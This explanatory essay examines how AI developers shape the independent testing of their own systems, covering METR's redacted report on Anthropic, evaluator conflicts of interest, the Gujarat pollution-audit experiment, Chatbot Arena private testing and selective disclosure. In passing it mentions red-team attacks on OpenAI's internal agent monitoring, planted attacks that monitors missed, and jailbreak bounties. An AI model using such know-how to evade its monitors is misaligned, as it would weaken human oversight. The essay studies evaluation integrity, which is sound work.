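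METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether findings depended on the missing material. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the highest-level conclusions.

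METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The remaining public evidence shows that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports some acceleration and is compatible with a doubling. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3, is not much narrower, so the unpublished evidence doesn't seem to have determined the speed very precisely.

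The redacted evidence matters more for judging what caused the increase. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. People would need to know AI's share to judge whether AI is starting to drive its own development, but they can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's argument is strongest in such a case, because an honest evaluator and an equally honest scientist could easily interpret the evidence differently.

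Anthropic also had power over what METR checked, before any question of redaction. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. It may have done so to avoid a finding or to protect its computing figures, which it treats as commercially sensitive. It can't have been hiding an existing finding, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that nobody has checked the division.

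METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Interviews with employees help evaluators decide which records to ask for and how to read them. Employees who fear for their jobs may say less, and their omissions, unlike redactions in a document, aren't marked.

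On 9 October 2026, during the negotiations, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

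Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who criticise it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules said. Whichever account is right, someone at OpenAI who isn't sure what they may tell METR now has a strong reason to say less. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

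### Telling a trade secret from bad news

Developers have good reasons to redact. They give evaluators access voluntarily for now, and few would show anyone their training methods if those methods might appear in a public report. Publishing some details, such as working jailbreak prompts, would also help attackers until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and in May had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. The risk of a break-in has little bearing on what a published report should contain, since anyone can read one.

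Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast, as Amodei has said, should take that risk seriously. However, the most informative evidence about acceleration will often show what causes it, so McCandlish's argument applies to the evidence outsiders most need to check.

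The case for withholding details is much weaker for safety methods. Cotra writes that companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at one company read another's reports to find out how it monitors its agents or trains its models to behave. Withholding those details slows rivals' progress on safety work that everyone wants them to do well.

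A reader can start by asking whether the stated reason for an omission fits what was left out. An estimate of which research methods produced the most progress could clearly help a competitor. A count of the planted attacks that monitoring missed would help a competitor little, if at all, so a developer that removed the count along with the method would be protecting its reputation. An evaluator can often publish the count without revealing the method.

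It also matters whether the evaluator was free to state its conclusion. When METR can say that a risk report failed to support its claim, or that a model may have crossed a warning threshold, the developer can't hide the bad news by removing the evidence. Readers still can't check the verdict, so they have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence. A reassuring verdict is worth much less if the developer has approval over the text.

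The right to report a redaction helps only if the evaluator gives specifics. Readers learn almost nothing from "Some material removed", but they can see from METR's table which conclusions have the least public support. An evaluator could also say whether the hidden evidence made it more worried or less. That would rarely reveal a trade secret, and a developer that refused to allow it would need to justify the refusal.

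Readers can't count on evaluators to explain informally what a report leaves out. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and asks them to avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task" outside official communications. The rule is sensible because even a denial can reveal what someone has seen. But if a company overstates what a redacted report found, the evaluators best placed to correct it may have to stay quiet or negotiate another publication.

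Some information also stops being sensitive over time. According to METR's *Updates*, METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and published the results on 22 October. Bot Mutiny notes that the results describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. A three-month delay is reasonable if it gives a company time to fix a weakness. Once the weakness is fixed, security is no longer a good reason to remove the description of it.

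## Independence: who chooses and pays the challenger

An evaluator who is free to publish everything may still go easy on a developer. People often ask whether an evaluator is independent as though the answer had to be yes or no, but a restaurant critic can pay for her own dinner and still be the chef's cousin. In AI testing, independence has at least four parts:

- *selection*, meaning who picks the evaluator and who can drop it
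- *payment*, including payment in kind, such as free use of a model
- *future access*, or how much the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill for its next piece of work
- *closeness*, which covers friendships, marriages, past and future jobs, and shared beliefs about which risks matter.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses a simpler test. An assessor is "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" if it does not. By that standard, most evaluators the industry calls third-party are second-party, because they sign access agreements. Groves and colleagues admit that the line is often blurred. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anyone working in Anthropic's offices depends on it in some ways, so Anthropic presumably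 means that an evaluator should be able to survive without its business.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR does well on financial independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. It can afford not to, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

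In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and points out that METR accepts free tokens from the companies for research. Some free access is unavoidable, just as a food inspector doesn't pay for the sample, but free tokens for an evaluator's other research are closer to a gift.

Gyges also examines METR's funding. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient gave money to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, these investors are two steps removed from METR, and Gyges doesn't show that they influenced any finding.

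Close ties between challengers and AI companies are a bigger problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation finished. That answers the objection for this investigation, but the conflict would arise in any new one the same investigator led. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

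Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. But METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, so the flat "No" is too strong. Gyges's concerns about selection and future access are better supported. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, and METR has warned that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. METR is also small, with about 35 employees by Gyges's count, while Anthropic has thousands. EconoTimes reports that the team inside Anthropic has six people.

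### An evaluator that is also a business partner

Accenture's position is almost the reverse. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

Accenture is a big consulting firm with clients in many industries, so it could survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees. Its staff are less likely than METR's to share a social circle with Anthropic's researchers. But Anthropic chose the firm and is paying for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet.

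The fee may matter less than the rest of the relationship. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell. Paying the evaluation fee from a separate fund would not remove that conflict.

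The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Nobody has accused Faculty of anything like that, and its work has barely begun.

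### Rivals that test each other

Another developer can act as the challenger, since it already has the expertise and the computers and doesn't need a fee. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a formal deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives some of the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage.

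On those terms, neither company could have delayed the other's launches or examined how it supervised its models in training.

A rival also has the opposite bias from a paid evaluator. OpenAI gains if Anthropic's model looks dangerous, so readers should trust a favorable verdict from OpenAI more than an alarming one. But when two developers test each other's models, each can retaliate, and if both have something to lose, they may go easy on each other without ever agreeing to. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which might make leniency less likely, but Curi reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for such reviews.

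| Challenger | Selection | Payment | Future access | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Donors, plus free tokens from developers | Anthropic can end it | Strong social ties |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic hired it | Anthropic | Anthropic can end it, and Accenture has other business to lose | Commercial partners |
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other | By mutual agreement | Each covers its own costs | Either can withdraw | Rivals in the same small field |

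In all three cases, the developer helped choose its tester and could end the arrangement. The cases don't show how much this changes the findings, because nobody knows what a tester chosen differently would have reported about the same systems.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have measured that for factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took pollution readings and sent a report to the regulator.

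The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams, required them to renew their certificates every two years, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

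Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them into a reformed scheme and left the others with the ordinary one. The reformed scheme made these changes:

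- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Outside technical staff returned to a random 20% of the auditors' visits and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

In the final season, the researchers also re-checked a sample of the ordinary audits to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

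Under the ordinary scheme, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, reports that an auditor's report under this scheme was 29 percentage points more likely than a re-check to show that a plant met the standard. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths. By the end, the average reading from auditors in the reformed scheme was statistically no lower than the average re-check.

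Some auditors worked in both schemes at once, and they reported more honestly about the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement was not only due to the lottery assigning better auditors to the reformed scheme.

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less. The decline came mainly from plants that had been releasing the most water pollution, which were the most likely to face expensive penalties.

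One small weakness is that the researchers removed 160 of the 633 plants after the lottery because they turned out not to need an audit. This can unbalance the groups, but the researchers did it in both, and the remaining plants in the two groups looked alike on nearly everything the researchers checked.

### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues describe an auditor as weighing the future business that a lenient report brings against the risk of losing the right to audit. In a simplified form, leniency pays when

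*V* > *q* × *L*,

where *V* is the value of that future business, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss if caught. Suppose a false report is worth 20,000 rupees in repeat work, and getting caught would cost the auditor 200,000. At a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 10,000 rupees, so lying pays. At 20%, it is 40,000 and lying doesn't pay, even if the plant still chooses the auditor.

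Random assignment and central payment lower *V*, re-checks raise *q*, and bonuses for accuracy raise *L*. The experiment made all these changes in the same plants, so it shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed or whether the pooled fund and the re-checks would have worked without each other.

Reporting improved further when accuracy pay began in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that the pay had an effect of its own. But that change was not assigned by lottery, and auditors might have improved in the second year anyway, for instance because they had seen that the re-checks were real.

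### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a large *V*, because it needs access to unreleased models to do its work. Like the plants, developers have thresholds to stay under. Gujarat's auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, so an AI evaluator would probably feel the most pressure when a dangerous-capability score is near a threshold.

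Testing AI also differs greatly from testing a chimney, because a technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same gas, but no instrument can measure the risk from a model. A second team could re-run a benchmark or re-score a random sample of transcripts, which would catch invented or careless results. Such checks would be much less useful for a conclusion such as "the risk is very low", on which honest experts can disagree.

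Gujarat's plants were also required to submit an audit. A plant that didn't could in principle be closed and lose its water and electricity, though some skipped the audit by arguing that the rule didn't apply to them. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse to let it in.

The auditors' dishonesty in Gujarat was also cruder than anything known in AI evaluation. Nobody has shown that a leading AI evaluator made up a number, and evaluators with reputations to protect would lose a lot by doing so. It would therefore be wrong to assume that 29% of favourable AI evaluations are false, or that a pooled fund would remove four-fifths of any bias. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other countries or industries.

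The experiment shows that an audited company can still buy the answer it wants when certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion exist on paper. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees.

### Government testers

A government can pay evaluators from taxes, so it doesn't depend on developers for business. It may also have the power to demand access to their systems. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the data, and carmakers aren't expected to choose the engineers who run the tests.

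The US centre for testing AI is much weaker. It evaluated DeepSeek's models under its former name, CAISI, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. METR's recent commitments are seven times that $10 million, though they may be spread over several years. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since.

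Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House had grown closer and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

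Critics fear officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a tester with a bigger budget can run better tests and still face pressure over what it reports.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August. This is a more definite problem than the reporting line, because outsiders can no longer examine the centre's methods and scores for signs of political pressure, as they could with its DeepSeek evaluation.

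Government funding doesn't guarantee access either. American developers share models with the centre voluntarily, so it may worry about offending them for the same reason METR does.

In a separate part of the Gujarat experiment, government teams inspected some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The teams found more violations, but in the preliminary results the plants did not pollute significantly less. Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. More government testing of AI models might likewise change little if bad results have no consequences.

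### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would separate testers from developers without making them government employees. The leading companies would each pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. At the time of the proposal, in July 2025, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified, and choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would switch to testing a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

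Cost is the weakest objection to this. Under its planned investment with Accenture, Anthropic alone would spend at least $200 million a year, four to twenty times what Koivula and Tlaie asked of each company. That money is for building capacity as well as for evaluations, but it shows that a developer can afford far more than the proposed fee. Developers would find it harder to give up control over who receives the money.

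The shortage of qualified evaluators is more serious. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them by lottery, but if only five groups can assess a leading model and three have close ties to its developer, a lottery would have only two to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also exclude some of the people who know the systems best. The paper also suggests letting auditors subcontract or form teams to cover missing skills, but the subcontractors could have the same conflicts.

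Assigning evaluators could also slow testing down. Each new evaluator needs security checks and time to learn the company's systems. If the assigned team needs a month to get started and the developer plans to release the model in two weeks, the developer can easily argue for going ahead without the team. A fund could avoid some of this delay by assigning evaluators for a year or two at a time, well before any launch.

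The companies might also capture the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could help start it, but the Forum's members are the developers under test. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent administrator and would give industry and civil society a say in running the fund, but a few companies would still supply most of the money and could threaten to leave.

A single fund would also give evaluators a strong reason to please whoever ran it, though they would no longer fear any particular developer. An evaluator that works for five developers might lose a fifth of its work if it offends one of them. If one fund handed out all the work, an evaluator that offended the fund could lose all of it. Published reasons for each assignment, and fixed terms that the fund can't cut short, would reduce this risk.

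Brundage and colleagues say that the field should "urgently" explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for public disclosure of financial ties. Brundage's many co-authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, who would have to make those disclosures. Disclosure is easy and could start now, but in Gujarat auditors filed false reports even though the regulator knew that the plants paid them.

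### Evaluators who share an outlook

Neither a lottery nor a central fund would help much if all the qualified evaluators thought alike. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the top companies.

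These two complaints involve opposite biases, since fear of AI would make an evaluator harsher and friendship with its builders would make one more lenient. The biases could partly cancel out, but there is no guarantee that they would.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. These points explain the ties and are a good defence of hiring such people, but they don't remove any bias the ties may cause.

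Evaluators with the same training and worries may also overlook the same things. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models introduce security flaws into the software they write, or how much their answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has a reason to criticize other people's, but anyone can check whether a given evaluation includes those measurements.

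Accenture has something to offer despite its commercial ties. Anthropic says the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations, and that knowledge could lead Faculty to problems METR would not look for. The two evaluators also have different conflicts of interest. If they examined the same safeguard without seeing each other's drafts and both found it weak, neither METR's views on AI risk nor Accenture's sales of Claude would easily explain the result. A shared finding that the safeguard was strong would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic chose both evaluators.

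## Does control over the terms bias the claims? The argument tested

In Gujarat, economists could measure how much the auditors' reports improved once plants no longer chose and paid them. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI developers, so the case against their control of test terms depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers set important terms for tests of their own systems.
2. They gain more from one outcome than from the other.
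3. The terms change the outcomes.
4. Readers can't correct for terms they don't see.

If all four are true, published claims about AI systems should lean in the developers' favour.

This kind of lean is a *bias*, an error that on average goes in the same direction. A kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams is biased, while one that is wrong by up to 50 grams in either direction is only uncertain. A shopkeeper who knows that a scale adds 50 grams and still charges customers by it is deceiving them. The argument is about bias, so its conclusion could be true even if every developer were honest, and showing that AI test results are uncertain would not prove it.

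### How far the premises hold

Developers set the terms when outsiders need something only the developer has. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders usually get non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as controlling its resources only if no provider can withdraw them at will, and hardly anyone who tests an unreleased model meets that standard. Developers have much less control over tests of open-weight models, or over contests run by an organisation such as Metaculus, so the argument doesn't cover those results.

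Developers usually want a test to come out a particular way, although a high score for hacking skill can help or hurt them. They also have a reason to want accurate results, because a company that misjudges its own model may release something that harms its customers. But a company can test honestly in private and still publish only the flattering results.

The terms of a test can change its results. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by almost 30 points depending on the harness, and KataGo loses to amateurs who have learned one trick. But these changes don't always favour the developer. To bias a test through its terms, a developer has to know beforehand which terms will help. It can easily predict that a shorter deadline will, since attackers with less time are less likely to succeed, but it may have to guess which harness or set of questions will.

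A developer doesn't have to guess if it can run the test several times and decide afterwards which result to publish.

### The best of 27 equal versions

Suppose a developer makes 27 equally good versions of a chatbot and has each one tested. Each score will differ a little from the true value by chance, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. If the errors follow a bell curve and the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The chance that it will be too low is (1/2)^27, or one in 134 million, because all 27 scores would have to fall below the true value.

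The published score is genuine, and nobody had to predict which version would be lucky. A reader who sees only that score has no reason to adjust it, though one who knew about the other 26 versions could subtract two standard errors.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Something close to this happened on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a popular website for ranking language models. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores. A model that scores *d* points higher than another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53%.

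In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models that developers were testing under codenames. Meta had 27 of these in March, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months, the start-up Reka had one and academic labs had none. Developers saw the scores of their private versions and did not have to publish them. The paper's conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

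Nobody outside Meta and the site knows how the other versions scored, so the researchers had to estimate how much a developer could gain this way. In their paper's simulations, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points according to a summary, and testing 20 adds about 50 according to the main text. The site's organisers replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had drawn the simulated scores from a bell curve whose width they chose arbitrarily. The organisers' own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

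A rough calculation supports the organisers' figure, at least for equally good versions. If a model wins about half of its *n* votes, the standard error of that share is 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the standard error is about 347/√*n* points. The expected gain is this standard error multiplied by the average number of standard errors by which the top-scoring version exceeds its true score by chance.

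| Equal versions tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These figures ignore ties and any error in the opponents' scores. They are far below 100 points, but a small gain can still change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but it also supports the researchers' point, because a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places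 through luck alone.

When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The organisers have a better defence here. *Feedback on Figure 7*, their technical reply, separates luck, which fades as new votes come in, from real differences between versions, which a benchmark is meant to detect. If a developer tests several versions and sells the best one, its customers benefit.

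That defence works only if customers get the version that earned the score. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. The organisers then added the version the public could download.

Private tests also let a developer collect visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and increased the site's share of that data from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the live site. Even so, the much smaller gains on other tasks suggest that the models mostly learned to do well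 on that kind of test.

Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on LMArena, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. This answers the charge of secret favours well, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection. If every developer tested 27 versions, they would all gain about the same amount and the ranking would hardly change, but Meta tested 27 and Reka tested one.

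The organisers later changed the rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that a developer tested privately gets a score marked "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it.

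Fresh votes correct well for lucky scores, because the developer chose the version before those votes existed. But developers may still test several versions, withdraw any of them and keep the results private, so readers don't learn how many versions lost. Arena argues that AI companies test many variations privately anyway, and that its site gives the public a say in which ones they keep. Pre-release testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

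Most other tests have no steady supply of fresh votes. A system as easy to break as the one in Anthropic's public demonstration would have about a 28% chance of a clean result, meaning that no hunter succeeded, in a 4,720-hour bounty. If a developer ran three such bounties and announced only the best result, it would have a 1 − 0.72³ = 63% chance of having a clean one to announce. Anthropic did not do this, since it published the rounds in which hunters succeeded. But if a less open company published a single clean result, readers couldn't tell whether it had run other bounties.

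### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work implying that selective disclosure should fail to hide bad results. Suppose five developers have test results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best, and can prove their results at no cost. If everyone stays silent, readers assume the average, which is 3. The developers with 4 and 5 therefore publish. Readers then know that a silent developer has 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The silent developers now have 1 or 2, so the developer with 2 has a reason to publish. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its result.

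Economists call this *unravelling*. If it happened in AI testing, readers could correct for hidden results by assuming the worst, and the argument's fourth premise would be false.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory on 324 people with a game much like this example. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. But most senders with a 2 hid it, and they earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

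Players learned to distrust silence only when they were told the true number after every round and also took turns in both roles. Giving them overall disclosure rates late in the game was not enough. Readers of AI announcements are more like the players who got no feedback, since they rarely find out what an unpublished test showed.

Unravelling also requires readers to know that the developer has a result. In the game, the receiver always knew that the sender had a number, but visitors to Chatbot Arena could not know that Meta was privately testing 27 versions. OpenAI announced its biology bounties, so its silence about the outcomes is more suspicious, though still hard to interpret. A developer can also avoid having a result it might need to explain by not running the test.

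A company may withhold a result because it is bad, or because publishing it would reveal a working attack or help a competitor. As long as some companies withhold good results for good reasons, readers who assume the worst will often be wrong. Good results are also hard to prove, because readers can learn little from a number if they can't check the harness, the attempts and the scoring behind it.

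The theory fails for a different reason when a developer publishes the best of 27 scores. The developer hasn't been silent. It has published a true number, and nothing appears to be missing. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes a similar point about voluntary model documentation, where developers can highlight good benchmarks and say little about limitations.

Unravelling probably does work for well-known public tests with a standard setup. If every leading developer normally reports a score on such a test and one leaves the score out of its launch results, specialists will notice and suspect a poor result. Unravelling works least well for tests that only the developer knows about.

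However, hidden testing isn't always bad for the public. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that tests a product and a decision maker who can withdraw it from sale. Under some conditions, both do better when the company can test in private and choose what to reveal, plausibly because a company that must show every result may run fewer tests. So even if selective publication biases what readers see, requiring companies to publish every result could leave readers with less evidence.

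### What drug trials show

Drug companies also test their own products, and researchers have studied the results for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, but the evidence for this was of low quality. There were too few data on harmful effects to show a difference either way.

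Standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A well-run test can therefore still be part of a biased record.

But companies may simply pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

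Most of that effect came from selective publication. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Observable features such as dosage and the patients' age explained little of it. If AI developers behave similarly, their choice of which results to publish may distort the record more than the terms of any single test.

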